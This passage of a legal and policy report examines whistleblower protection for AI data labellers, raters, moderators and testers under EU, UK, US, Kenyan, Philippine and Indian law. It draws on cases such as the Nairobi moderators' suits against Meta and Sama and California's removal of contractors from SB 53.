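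Before Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026, a worker with a concern about AI had to fit it under a subject the Directive already covered. A report that a developer had trained a model on stolen medical records could count as a data-protection matter, but reporting a breach of a duty found only in the AI Act was much riskier. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) commentary *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argued that the Act was a product-safety law and that the Directive already covered it. The official position was more cautious, and Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) gives August 2026 as the start of legal protection.

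People who reported before then may still lack protection. The Directive requires whistleblowers to have had reasonable grounds, when they reported, to believe that the information fell within its scope. Someone who reported a breach of the AI Act in spring 2026 and lost a contract that autumn could struggle to meet this condition.

According to METR (2026), the Act's duties on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, began in August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm to public health, safety and the like. Because of these duties, the employee in LawAI's biological-weapons example could report a breach of the Act if the developer sold the model in the EU without taking adequate precautions.

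The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026, changed the rules whose violations people can report, but not Article 87 itself. It postponed most duties for "high-risk" systems, which include certain safety components of products, until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. These duties include quality standards for training data, the part of the Act most relevant to invented labels.

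A labeller who reports invented labels in a high-risk system cannot yet cite a breach of those standards. The Directive also covers potential breaches that are "very likely to occur", so the labeller might argue that the developer will break the rules once they apply. That argument is weak for a system already on sale, because most such systems will be exempt from the new duties unless their design changes significantly.

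The amendments also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child-abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. They made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so a report about a developer's chatbot would usually go to the AI Office rather than to a national regulator.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

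In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which accepts reports from people with a professional connection to a company that the Office supervises. These include contractors, according to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous while answering questions through a secure inbox.

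AIWI reports that three staff members receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. The Office has promised to meet the Directive's deadlines for replies. AIWI is not neutral, because it advised on drafting the channel's policies, but it acknowledges that it cannot verify whether the Office keeps its promises. Someone with no professional connection to the company can use the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* instead.

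People outside the EU may use the whistleblower tool, but AIWI warns that they get no EU protection from retaliation. Their main protection is anonymity, which is easily lost when only a few people had access to a file, since a manager can guess which of them reported it.

### Promises in the code of practice

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Its 21 full signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission, 2025). Meta is not listed, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

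That chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, requires signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture". Its examples include telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against "any person" who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they acquired in work for the company.

This wording is broader than the Directive because it covers risks as well as breaches of law and has no test of employment status, so it could include a vendor's staff in Nairobi. But it is only an example of good practice, in a list whose items are joined by "and/or", and it gives nobody a right to sue. A whistleblower could tell the AI Office that a signatory had retaliated, and the Office could take that into account when judging whether the company was following the code.

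### Gaps in the law and in national versions of it

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market or into service, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Testers do much of their most important work in that period. They could still report that a release was likely to break the law, but Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the Directive would protect a report about a model that a developer uses internally and never sells.

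Pay and working conditions are another gap in the Directive. The EU's Economic and Social Committee's *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* reports that many of the people consulted thought the scope too narrow on workplace matters. A moderator who reports that a vendor provides no psychological care may have to rely on ordinary labour law. In 2024 the EU adopted a law that will require very large companies to look for human-rights abuses at their suppliers. It added this law to the Directive's list, but has since postponed and narrowed the law.

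National laws also differ. All 27 member states had passed laws to implement the Directive by April 2026, but none fully complied with it, according to Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026). The Commission found in 2024 that states had narrowed the subjects and people covered, and had made protection depend on the whistleblower's motive, which the Directive does not allow (Whistleblowing International Network's *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection*). A summary on the legal news site JD Supra adds that the rules on exemption from liability, which matter to anyone who has signed an NDA, needed improvement.

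These faults are serious because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. If a national law wrongly leaves out freelancers, a court must interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as the law's wording allows. If the wording does not allow it, the freelancer may have a claim against the state but probably has none against the platform. Some countries protect more than the Directive requires. French law protects reports of a threat to the public interest even if nobody has broken a rule, although it excludes people who receive direct payment for reporting.

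### A report from Nairobi

Suppose a US developer sells a chatbot in the EU, and an employee of an outsourcing firm in Nairobi finds images of child abuse in the chatbot's training data. Article 4 appears to cover her, because she works under the direction of a supplier and the article has no residence requirement.

She also needs a breach that the Directive covers. The EU's criminal law on child abuse is not on the Directive's list, so the best candidate is the AI Act's new ban. The ban applies if a system's training or design makes images of child abuse a foreseeable and reproducible output and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Finding such images in the training data is evidence that the output is foreseeable and reproducible, but reveals little about the safeguards. She needs reasonable grounds to believe there is a breach, even if she turns out to be wrong. She should describe where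 the images are and not copy them, since possessing them may be a crime that the Directive does not excuse.

She can then report anonymously to the AI Office, in English. Her report could lead to action against the developer, because the Office can order it to keep and hand over documents and can fine it for a breach. The Office's inspectors can enter business premises only inside the EU, so they could not search the firm in Nairobi. If she knows the project only by a nickname, the Office may first have to work out whose model it is.

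If the firm discovers who she is and dismisses her, the Directive is unlikely to help. Koivula and Koch read it as protecting people whose working relationship is governed by EU law. In their view, this includes people outside the EU with EU employment contracts, but someone in Nairobi with a Kenyan contract would not qualify.

She could argue that the text contains no such limit, but she would still need a court that could hear her case. European courts ordinarily have no jurisdiction over a Kenyan firm that dismisses someone who works in Kenya. If a developer based in Paris had demanded her dismissal, she could sue the developer there, but the court would normally apply the law of the country where the harm occurred, so she would probably have to rely on Kenyan law. A colleague doing the same work for the same firm in Dublin could use the Irish law that implements the Directive.

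The freelancer in the Philippines who reports invented labels is in an even weaker position, because the same problem of distance applies and the AI Act's standards for training data are not yet in force.

### "Workers" in the United Kingdom

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added Britain's whistleblower rules to the Employment Rights Act 1996. They protect a worker who reasonably believes that a report is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger, including danger to anyone's health or safety, whether or not a law is broken. The employee in LawAI's example could therefore qualify in London even if no British rule governed the model's release. Workers may also report another company's misconduct directly to that company, so a vendor's employee could take a concern about the developer to the developer itself.

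Only "workers" have these rights. The term includes employees and people who have contracted to do work personally, unless the other party is a client or customer of their own business. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that Uber drivers were workers, whatever their contracts said, because Uber set the fares and closely controlled how they worked. In 2023 it ruled against Deliveroo riders who wanted union recognition, largely because they were free to send someone else in their place. A labelling platform that sets the pay, monitors the work and forbids people to share accounts looks more like Uber than Deliveroo.

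For whistleblowing, section 43K of the Employment Rights Act 1996 extends the definition of "worker" to people whom a third party supplies to do work, such as agency staff, if the supplier or the end user largely sets their terms. In *McTigue v University Hospitals Bristol* (2016), an appeal tribunal held that an agency nurse might also bring a claim against the hospital where she worked, because the hospital did not have to be the only one that set her terms. The extended definition helps a tester whom an agency places in a developer's office, but it is less likely to help someone who labels data at a vendor's own premises, because the vendor is selling a service rather than supplying staff.

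In the table, the first four hypothetical workers are now in Europe, and each reports either a breach of the AI Act in the EU or a danger to safety in Britain.

| Worker | If they worked in the EU | If they worked in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance tester whom a developer hires directly | Yes, as a self-employed person | Only if the developer is not a client of the tester's own business |
| Employee of an outside evaluator with no paid contract | Yes, and the evaluator may have its own claim if it loses access | Yes against the evaluator, but probably not against the developer |
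| Employee of a data vendor | Yes, and possibly against the developer too | Yes against the vendor, and against the developer only if section 43K applies |
| Freelancer on a labelling platform | Yes, as a self-employed person | Probably, if the platform controls the work closely and requires them to do it personally |

British reform has so far done little to change who is protected. The Employment Rights Act 2025 made sexual harassment an explicit subject for protected reports from April 2026, but it did not extend whistleblower protection to all self-employed people or create the independent Office of the Whistleblower that campaigners want. In 2025 the Court of Appeal confirmed that the rules generally exclude outside job applicants, whom the Directive covers.

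The government has also promised to consult on merging "employees" and "workers" into a single category. That would simplify the law for people already in either group. A freelance tester with several clients would still not be covered unless Parliament adopted a wider definition of who counts as a worker specifically for whistleblowing law.

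## Data workers who spoke out, and the limits of law across borders, 2019 to 2026

Few of the data workers who have spoken publicly since 2019 relied on a whistleblower law. They went to journalists, unions, politicians and labour courts, and most complained about pay, trauma or dismissal. Some also gave information relevant to whether an AI system is safe or legal.

### Daniel Motaung and the Nairobi moderators

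In 2019 the outsourcing firm Sama recruited Daniel Motaung from South Africa to moderate Facebook posts in Nairobi. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*, his court filings claim that Sama advertised such jobs under titles like "call centre agents" and did not warn applicants about disturbing material. He was later diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder and severe depression. He tried to form a union, and Sama dismissed him soon afterwards. Sama says he bullied and coerced colleagues. It also accused him of putting its relationship with Meta at "great risk", a reason a supplier might give for dismissing any worker who embarrasses a large client.

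Motaung had signed a non-disclosure agreement, but he told his story to Time magazine, which published it in February 2022. In May he sued Sama and Meta in Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court. Kenya had no general whistleblower statute, so he relied on constitutional rights to freedom of association, dignity, privacy and fair working conditions. He asked for compensation for current and former moderators, and for the same pay scale and health care as Meta's own employees.

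In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop moderating content and make its moderators redundant. Forty-three of them sued in March, and the group grew to about 185. They called the redundancy a sham and a reprisal for Motaung's case, as Kenya Law's *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024) records. Sama replied that it was abolishing every moderator's job, so it had not singled anyone out.

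The moderators also alleged that Meta had told Majorel, the firm that took over the work, not to hire anyone from Sama. None of those who applied to Majorel got an interview, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*. Majorel said it chose its own staff. If the moderators are right, Meta punished people it had never employed by changing suppliers and telling the new one not to hire them.

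### Whether they can sue Meta in Kenya

Meta asked the court to remove it from both cases. Its lawyers argued that it was a foreign company with no presence in Kenya, had never employed the moderators, and was not bound by the Kenyan constitution. Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lawyer, answered that Facebook has millions of Kenyan users, earns money from them and pays Kenya's digital services tax. She cited an Australian ruling that an American company carried on business in Australia because it had many online customers there. Kenya Law's *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024) sets out these arguments.

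In February 2023 a judge kept Meta in Motaung's case, although Motaung had not obtained the permission needed to serve court papers abroad, and gave him a chance to obtain it. In April another judge ruled that the court could hear the second case, whether the alleged violations took place in a physical or a virtual space within Kenya. On 20 September 2024 the Court of Appeal upheld both rulings, according to Eastleigh Voice.

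These decisions allow a trial against Meta but do not make it liable. Another judge, Byram Ongaya, had gone further in June 2023. He called Meta the moderators' "true employer", in the words of *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023), a statement by Foxglove, a British group that supports the moderators. He also ordered the companies to keep the moderators in work until the trial, pay for psychiatric care and not retaliate against anyone over the suit.

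The Court of Appeal let the moderators' cases against Meta proceed, but on the same day it cancelled those orders, which would have kept them employed in the meantime. It held that Ongaya had decided issues at a preliminary stage that only a trial could settle, according to The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts*. Muthoni (2024), in *Loss and win for Meta and moderators*, adds that the judges objected that the orders had no fixed end.

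Settlement talks failed in October 2023. In April 2026 the labour court ordered Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director, to answer questions about a sworn statement she made for the company. The moderators dispute her claims that Meta took no part in hiring or dismissing them and that its moderation system had no surveillance features, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). Her evidence could be very important because a court is more likely to treat a client as an employer if the client tracks and directs the work.

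In November 2026, Sama told its creditors that it was liquidating and cited lawsuits (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). If its assets run out, Meta may be the only defendant able to pay. The moderators want $1.6 billion, according to AP. Seven years after his dismissal, Motaung has still not had a trial.

### Sama's work for OpenAI

In late 2021 Sama agreed to label passages of text for OpenAI, which needed examples of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech to train a filter for its models. Time reported in January 2023 that the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Some described lasting distress from what they had read. These complaints were about the job, and the project itself had a safety purpose.

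In early 2022, in a second project, Sama collected about 1,400 sexual and violent images for OpenAI. Time reported that internal records classed some of them as child sexual abuse. Possessing such images is a crime in many countries. OpenAI said it had never asked for that category and had not opened the files, and it blamed a miscommunication. Sama said OpenAI had added illegal categories to its instructions after the work began. Sama stopped the project and ended its other contracts with OpenAI months early.

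The companies give conflicting accounts of who asked for what. A worker who saved the instructions could have helped an investigator settle the question, but copying them would probably have broken a confidentiality agreement, and copying the images might have been an offence.

In July 2023 four former workers on the OpenAI text project petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate their treatment and the outsourcing industry. A petition can prompt an inquiry, but it gives a worker no claim for a lost job. The Nairobi workers organising against technology companies included people who had worked on ChatGPT (Hellerstein, 2023, *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*).

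### Google's contracted raters

The clearest warning about a product came from Ed Stackhouse, who rated Google's AI answers in the United States for the vendor Appen. In May 2023 he wrote to Congress that raters had too little time to check the answers, and that this could make Google's chatbot, then called Bard, dangerous. Appen dismissed him and five other raters about two weeks later, citing business conditions. Their union complained to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces American law on collective action by employees.

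In December 2024 TechCrunch reported that GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by Hitachi, had stopped letting raters skip questions outside their expertise. The firm told them instead to rate the parts they understood and note what they did not. A rater with no medical training might therefore grade an answer about a rare disease. Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings do not directly change its algorithms. This makes the practice less alarming, but raters still cannot report false medical claims that they do not recognise.

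Wired reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic had dismissed more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI. Some of them had been campaigning over pay and job security. Two complained to the NLRB, and one of them said he had lost his job for raising pay transparency. Retaliation against any one worker would be hard to prove, because GlobalLogic dismissed so many people at once and a company can cut a project for ordinary commercial reasons.

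The law they used protects employees who act together over their working conditions, whether or not the employer has broken another law. It does not protect independent contractors, and it may not protect employees who criticise a product without mentioning their jobs. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes, because the leaflets did not mention their dispute over working conditions. A rater who writes "this chatbot is dangerous" is therefore in a weaker position than one who writes "we get too little time to catch dangerous answers".

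### xAI's tutors

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, employed many of its data workers directly and called them tutors. In September 2025 Business Insider reported on interviews with more than 30 current and former workers. Twelve said that they had come across sexually explicit material, and some had seen users ask for child-abuse images. xAI told its staff to flag illegal material internally.

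American law requires online services to report apparent child-abuse material to a national clearing house once they know of it. The clearing house told Business Insider it had received no such reports from xAI that year. The lack of reports does not by itself prove that xAI broke the law, because the tutors' descriptions do not show whether every item met the legal test or what xAI's managers knew. But the tutors knew that internal flags existed, and an investigator could have compared those flags with the company's reports.

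By the end of January 2026, regulators in Britain, the European Union and California were investigating Grok over sexualised images of women and children. The tutors had described part of the problem four months earlier. xAI cut about 500 tutors in September 2025 to concentrate on specialists, but published accounts don't link those job losses to the reports about images. An employee in California who reported illegal images to the authorities could have relied on section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code.

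### Footage from Meta's glasses

After Sama stopped moderating content, it focused on labelling data, including video from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. In February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published interviews with Sama staff. The newspapers spoke to more than 30 employees, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Workers said they had watched footage of people undressing, using the toilet and having sex, and had seen bank card details. One worker, quoted in PetaPixel's *Disturbing Report Says Workers are Watching Private Footage Taken on Meta Smart* (2026), doubted that the wearers knew they were recording.

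Unlike the moderators' suits, this was mainly a report about a product. Meta's terms warn that it may review what people share with its AI in some cases, according to Business Standard (2026), so the existence of human reviewers was not a secret, but the workers revealed what those reviewers could see. Their accounts helped draw attention to a US consumer lawsuit over the glasses' privacy claims (Fortune, 2026). Kenya's data protection commissioner confirmed on 31 March that the office had opened an investigation on its own initiative.

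Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the articles appeared, the BBC found (cited in Ars Technica, 2026, *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex*). On 16 April, Sama announced that 1,108 people in Nairobi would lose their jobs (Capital FM, 2026, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*). They had six days' notice (The Next Web, *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses*).

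HapaKenya (2026) reports that Sama attributed the loss to changes in its client's programmes. The timing makes a link to the articles plausible but does not prove one. Meta might also have left because a supplier's staff had described Meta customers' private videos to journalists. Meta could regard that disclosure as a breach of confidence even if a privacy regulator found it useful.

Whatever the motive, about 30 people spoke out and more than a thousand lost their jobs. A law that compensated only those who spoke would give their colleagues nothing, and a worker who expects the whole office to suffer has a strong reason to keep quiet. Kenyan redundancy law entitles the others to some money, including a month's pay if they don't get a month's notice, but the client's reason for leaving doesn't affect what they receive.

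### When a complaint about work is also a warning

Low pay and trauma are serious whether or not they affect an AI system. The Next Web reports that 81% of the 144 Sama moderators who had a clinical assessment had severe or extremely severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress. These moderators were claimants in a lawsuit, so the figure can't show how common such symptoms are among all moderators. It also doesn't measure whether these moderators made worse decisions about what to remove.

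Some complaints about work contain evidence about the product. Stackhouse's complaint about time limits was also a warning about unchecked answers, and GlobalLogic's instructions affected both a rater's job and the quality of the ratings. Someone who treats such a complaint as only a workload grievance may send it to the personnel department, where nobody will ask what it means for the model. In a good reporting channel, someone would ask the worker which tasks were affected, over what period, and whether anyone corrected the results.

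The distinction also affects which law applies. The moderators could rely on Kenya's constitution because they complained about their own treatment. The glasses annotators were mainly reporting harm to strangers, most of them in other countries, and Kenyan labour law protects workers who do that much less.

### Agreements, short contracts and closed accounts

The agreements that data workers sign often cover more than trade secrets. The Nairobi moderators have asked the court to declare that both their non-disclosure agreements and their promises not to disparage the companies are invalid. Non-disparagement promises can forbid criticism that reveals no secret. Fear of such agreements may be one reason most of the workers the labour-rights group Equidem approached in Colombia and Kenya refused to be interviewed.

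Security rules also make evidence hard to keep. The glasses annotators could not bring their own devices into the office, according to Business Standard. The rule protects the people in the videos, and a developer would deserve criticism for dropping it, but it means workers must rely on memory when they report to a regulator. They can write down project names, dates and file numbers after a shift, which might let an inspector find the original files, although a strict confidentiality agreement may forbid even that.

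An employer can also wait for a contract to expire. Some of the Nairobi moderators had contracts that would have ended before the court decided their case. Ongaya extended them, and Sama objected that a judge could not extend expired contracts. When the moderation hub closed, many migrant moderators were left without work permits, according to Conflict of Laws, a legal blog, and the moderators asked for protection from deportation. Sama's lawyers pointed out that workers can still sue after leaving the country, but it is harder to do so from abroad.

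On labelling platforms, the company can close a worker's account. In 2023, 34 of 36 Remotasks freelancers interviewed in the Philippines told the Washington Post that the platform, which is owned by Scale AI, had delayed, reduced or cancelled their pay. In March 2024 Remotasks shut down in Kenya at short notice and locked its workers there out. Neither the pay problems nor the shutdown was a response to whistleblowing, but retaliation against a whistleblower could look much the same.

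Direct monitoring by the client makes workers even more cautious. A former Sama worker whom Arends calls Grace said that Meta's own system recorded everything from her productivity to her bathroom breaks (Arends, 2026, *How AI’s Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*). This monitoring could also help workers in court, because it suggests that Meta controlled their working day.

Organising has made workers a little less isolated. In May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI products agreed to form a moderators' union in Nairobi. A union can pass on a concern without naming the person who raised it, but it cannot stop a client from moving the work to another country.

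### Why American retaliation law stops at the border

American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly provided otherwise. Even if it did not, a claim can succeed when the conduct the statute focuses on took place in the country. In whistleblower cases, courts have looked mainly at where the whistleblower worked. If they treated the fraud as the focus instead, a worker in Nairobi who exposed a Californian company might have a case.

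Ruben Carnero, who worked for Boston Scientific's subsidiaries in Argentina and Brazil, lost his job after telling managers in the United States that the subsidiaries were inflating their sales figures. In *Carnero v. Boston Scientific* (2006), the First Circuit appeals court held that section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not protect him, although the parent was an American public company and false sales figures could have misled its investors. The section does not mention workers abroad, and Congress had given the Labor Department no means of investigating in other countries.

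The court also noted that Congress had stated in the text of the same Act that another part applies abroad. That part makes it a crime to harm "any person", including their livelihood, for giving a law-enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. Its wording could protect a freelancer in the Philippines. But only federal prosecutors can enforce it, and the person who lost work cannot use it to claim compensation.

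Liu Meng-Lin, a Taiwanese compliance officer for Siemens in China, reported suspected corrupt payments connected with medical equipment sales in China and North Korea. He went first to his managers and, after his dismissal, to the SEC. In *Liu Meng-Lin v. Siemens* (2014), the Second Circuit rejected his claim under the Dodd-Frank Act. Siemens's shares traded in New York, but the court considered that too slight a connection to the United States when the employee, the employer and the alleged bribes were all abroad.

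*Daramola v. Oracle* (2024) is closer to a data worker's position, because Tayo Daramola worked remotely on a product for American customers. He lived in Montreal and worked for Oracle's Canadian subsidiary. He came to believe that Oracle was deceiving American colleges about bookstore software, told the company and the SEC, and resigned. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that neither Sarbanes-Oxley nor Dodd-Frank protected someone employed in Canada, even though the product's customers were American.

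An annotator in Nairobi who labels data for a Californian company's model would face the same objection. She could argue that managers in California had decided to punish her, but after *Daramola* a court would probably ask where she was employed. She could still seek an SEC whistleblower award, since foreigners are eligible.

The rule has sensible reasons behind it, since the Labor Department cannot inspect an office in Nairobi or reinstate someone there, and Kenya might object to American control over its employment contracts. But the rule also lets a company send work to countries where American law does not protect the workers who might notice something wrong. Congress could reduce that problem without regulating Kenyan employers. It could forbid American developers to demand or reward retaliation anywhere in their supply chains, and let workers who suffer such retaliation sue the developer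 in the United States.

### What workers can use in Kenya, the Philippines and India

None of the three countries had a general whistleblower law in force for the private sector at the end of 2025. Workers there have to look for protection in laws written for other purposes.

| Country | Law | Who can use it | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Employment Act 2007 | Employees | A complaint or legal case against the employer, unless it is irresponsible and unfounded |
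| Kenya | Bribery Act 2016 | People who report bribery | The report, by making it a crime to harass or intimidate them |
| Philippines | Labor Code | Employees | Complaints about wages |
| Philippines | Witness protection law of 1991 | Witnesses to serious crimes | Testimony, if the government admits them to its programme |
| India | Companies Act 2013 | Directors and employees of listed companies and some others | Concerns raised through the company's own channel |
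| India | Whistle Blowers Protection Act 2014 | Anyone | Reports about public officials, but the government has never brought it into force |

An employee in Nairobi who finds child-abuse images in a training set could use Kenya's Employment Act if her complaint was against the outsourcing firm. If she complained only about the foreign developer, the firm could argue that the Act's clause on complaints did not apply. She might still show that the firm dismissed her without a valid reason, and a court could then award her up to 12 months' pay, which would help her more than a right she could never enforce in California.

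Kenya's parliament has considered several whistleblower bills over the past decade. A general law would help her most if it covered reports about a client as well as an employer, and if it protected people whose contracts had expired. But the government also wants to attract outsourcing work. In *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (2026), a commentary on another case against Meta, Gathimba argues that the government has effectively taken the company's side. In 2024 a bill in Kenya's Senate proposed making the outsourcing firm, rather than its client, responsible for workers' claims. If that had been the law, the moderators might have had a claim only against Sama, which is now in liquidation.

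Campaigners, by contrast, want stricter rules. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators Who Say the Job Damaged* that the Oversight Lab, a Kenyan human rights organisation, has called for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. Stricter rules could drive some clients to other countries, as the government fears. But Nairobi's workers have already lost one large contract without them, so weak protection does not guarantee that the jobs will stay.

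A freelancer in the Philippines who refuses to invent data labels has very little legal protection. The Labor Code's ban on retaliation covers employees who complain about wages, and the witness protection programme is meant for criminal cases. Philippine legislators have repeatedly proposed a general whistleblower law, and a 2025 scandal over flood-control projects brought the proposal new support. Bills that arise from such scandals tend to focus on public money. To help this freelancer, a bill would have to cover private companies and people who are not employees.

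An employee of an Indian data vendor may have a formal reporting channel, but only if the vendor is listed, takes deposits from the public or has borrowed heavily. The company must provide safeguards against victimisation, though the Act does not clearly let a dismissed employee sue for retaliation. Karnataka, the state that includes Bengaluru, passed a law in 2025 that requires platforms to give covered gig workers written reasons and 14 days' notice before ending a contract. It is not a whistleblower law, and it is unclear whether it covers data labelling. If it does, a freelancer whose account might otherwise stop receiving tasks without explanation would have a written reason to challenge.

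### Contract terms and reporting lines

A developer can protect its suppliers' workers without a foreign parliament's permission by writing terms into its contract with the vendor and requiring the vendor to repeat them in every subcontract. The most useful terms would forbid retaliation, exempt reports to the authorities from every NDA, and require a written reason when a vendor dismisses someone or closes a worker's account.

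Some companies already have some of these measures in place. Google opens its helpline to vendors' staff and told Wired that it audits suppliers such as GlobalLogic against its code of conduct. But it regards the vendors as responsible for employment conditions. In its supplier code, Microsoft invites reports of misconduct and says it will not tolerate retaliation against people who make them in good faith. The Responsible Business Alliance, an industry group that includes both companies, requires suppliers to protect whistleblowers' identities and let workers raise concerns without fear of reprisal.

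Workers generally cannot enforce such codes. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2009), employees of Wal-Mart's suppliers in China, Bangladesh and other countries sued over breaches of the company's supplier code. The Ninth Circuit rejected their claims because the code gave Wal-Mart a right to inspect factories but did not promise the workers that it would. To protect workers, a developer's terms would have to state that workers may enforce them and name a court or arbitrator they can afford to use.

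Developers usually sanction a vendor by canceling its contract, which would punish the worker who reported the problem and everyone else in the office. A developer would do better to make the vendor pay the worker's lost wages, or to pay them itself and deduct the money from the vendor's next invoice. If the developer did end the contract, it could keep paying the vendor's staff for several months. Promising this would cost little compared with training a model, and would give workers less reason to fear that one report will close the office.

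A direct line to the developer also lets workers bypass a vendor that hides bad news from its client. It would work well for reports of made-up labels or an unsecured server, which the developer has every reason to want fixed. It is much less suitable for reports that the developer itself is breaking the law. Workers making such a report need contact details for a public authority, such as the EU's AI Office, which accepts reports from suppliers' staff outside Europe. Some workers know their project only by a nickname, so an independent hotline should hold a list that matches project names to developers and use it to identify the client for them.

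The garment industry has tried a stronger version of these contracts. After the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, over 200 clothing brands signed an agreement with trade unions on factory safety. Workers could complain to independent staff and refuse dangerous work, and the unions could take a brand to binding arbitration. Two brands together paid more than $2 million to settle such cases. AI developers could sign a similar agreement, but the garment brands signed theirs under intense public pressure, and inspectors can detect structural damage in a building more easily than invented labels in a dataset.

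## State AI laws and the removal of contractors from California's, 2024 to 2026

Americans who work on AI and have no claim under federal whistleblower law must rely on state law. California matters most because most of the large American developers are based there. For two years its legislature considered bills that would have protected contractors who deal with AI risks, but it removed contractors from the final bill 24 days before the governor signed it. New York already protected independent contractors under a general whistleblower law.

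### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, and those who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days OpenAI began releasing former employees from the promise. The San Francisco Public Press reported that William Saunders, a safety researcher who had resigned that February, later described the same terms to a Senate committee.

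In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements with its staff. Their letter, which The Washington Post obtained, alleged that the agreements required staff to seek the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for doing so. Either term would probably violate Rule 21F-17, the SEC's ban on impeding reports to the agency. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such reports and that it had already changed its exit terms.

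Between these two events, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it focuses on illegal acts, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

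The letter's requests concerned current and former employees. Freelance testers seldom have equity to lose, but a developer can stop hiring them, a risk the letter did not address.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature was already working on SB 1047, an AI safety bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required safety precautions from developers of the most expensive models and protected people who reported violations to the state's attorney general or labor commissioner. The bill's definition of "employee" also included contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, but only those involved in assessing or managing the risk of critical harm. It would have covered a freelancer who tested a model for dangerous abilities, but probably not one who labelled street signs. The Public Press therefore overstates the bill's reach when it describes it as protecting virtually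 everyone who comes into contact with AI development.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out large models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. His veto message did not criticise the whistleblower clause. The Public Press reports that he then convened a group of experts, who in June 2025 recommended whistleblower protection for contractors and third parties as well as employees.

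Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began in early 2025 as a proposal for whistleblower protection and a public computing centre. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *SB 53* (2025), reports the sponsors' argument that AI researchers and engineers will probably be the first to know that a product is dangerous, but that broad non-disclosure agreements may stop them from telling the government. The sponsors also wanted to protect reports of dangers that no law yet forbids.

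By July the bill also required developers to publish their safety plans. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analyses that version, which protected contractors and had a separate clause for outside organisations. Under that clause, a developer could not use a contract to stop a supplier of risk-assessment work, or the supplier's staff, from reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority or the developer itself. An outside evaluator could therefore have made such a report despite an NDA, but the clause did not forbid the developer from withdrawing the evaluator's access afterwards.

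The bill still covered contractors on 2 September, when the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a summary for members, described protections for "employees and contractors of large developers". Three days later, the bill no longer protected contractors. The Legislature's summary of the new text lists "Removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" as the eleventh of 13 recent amendments. In a new analysis for a hearing on 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that "third parties, such as red-teamers or auditors, are not protected". Red-teamers are people who attack a model to find its faults.

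The clause for outside organisations was also removed. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Ganz and Koch point out that a developer can now use an NDA to stop an evaluator from taking an ignored warning to a regulator, or even to the developer's own board.

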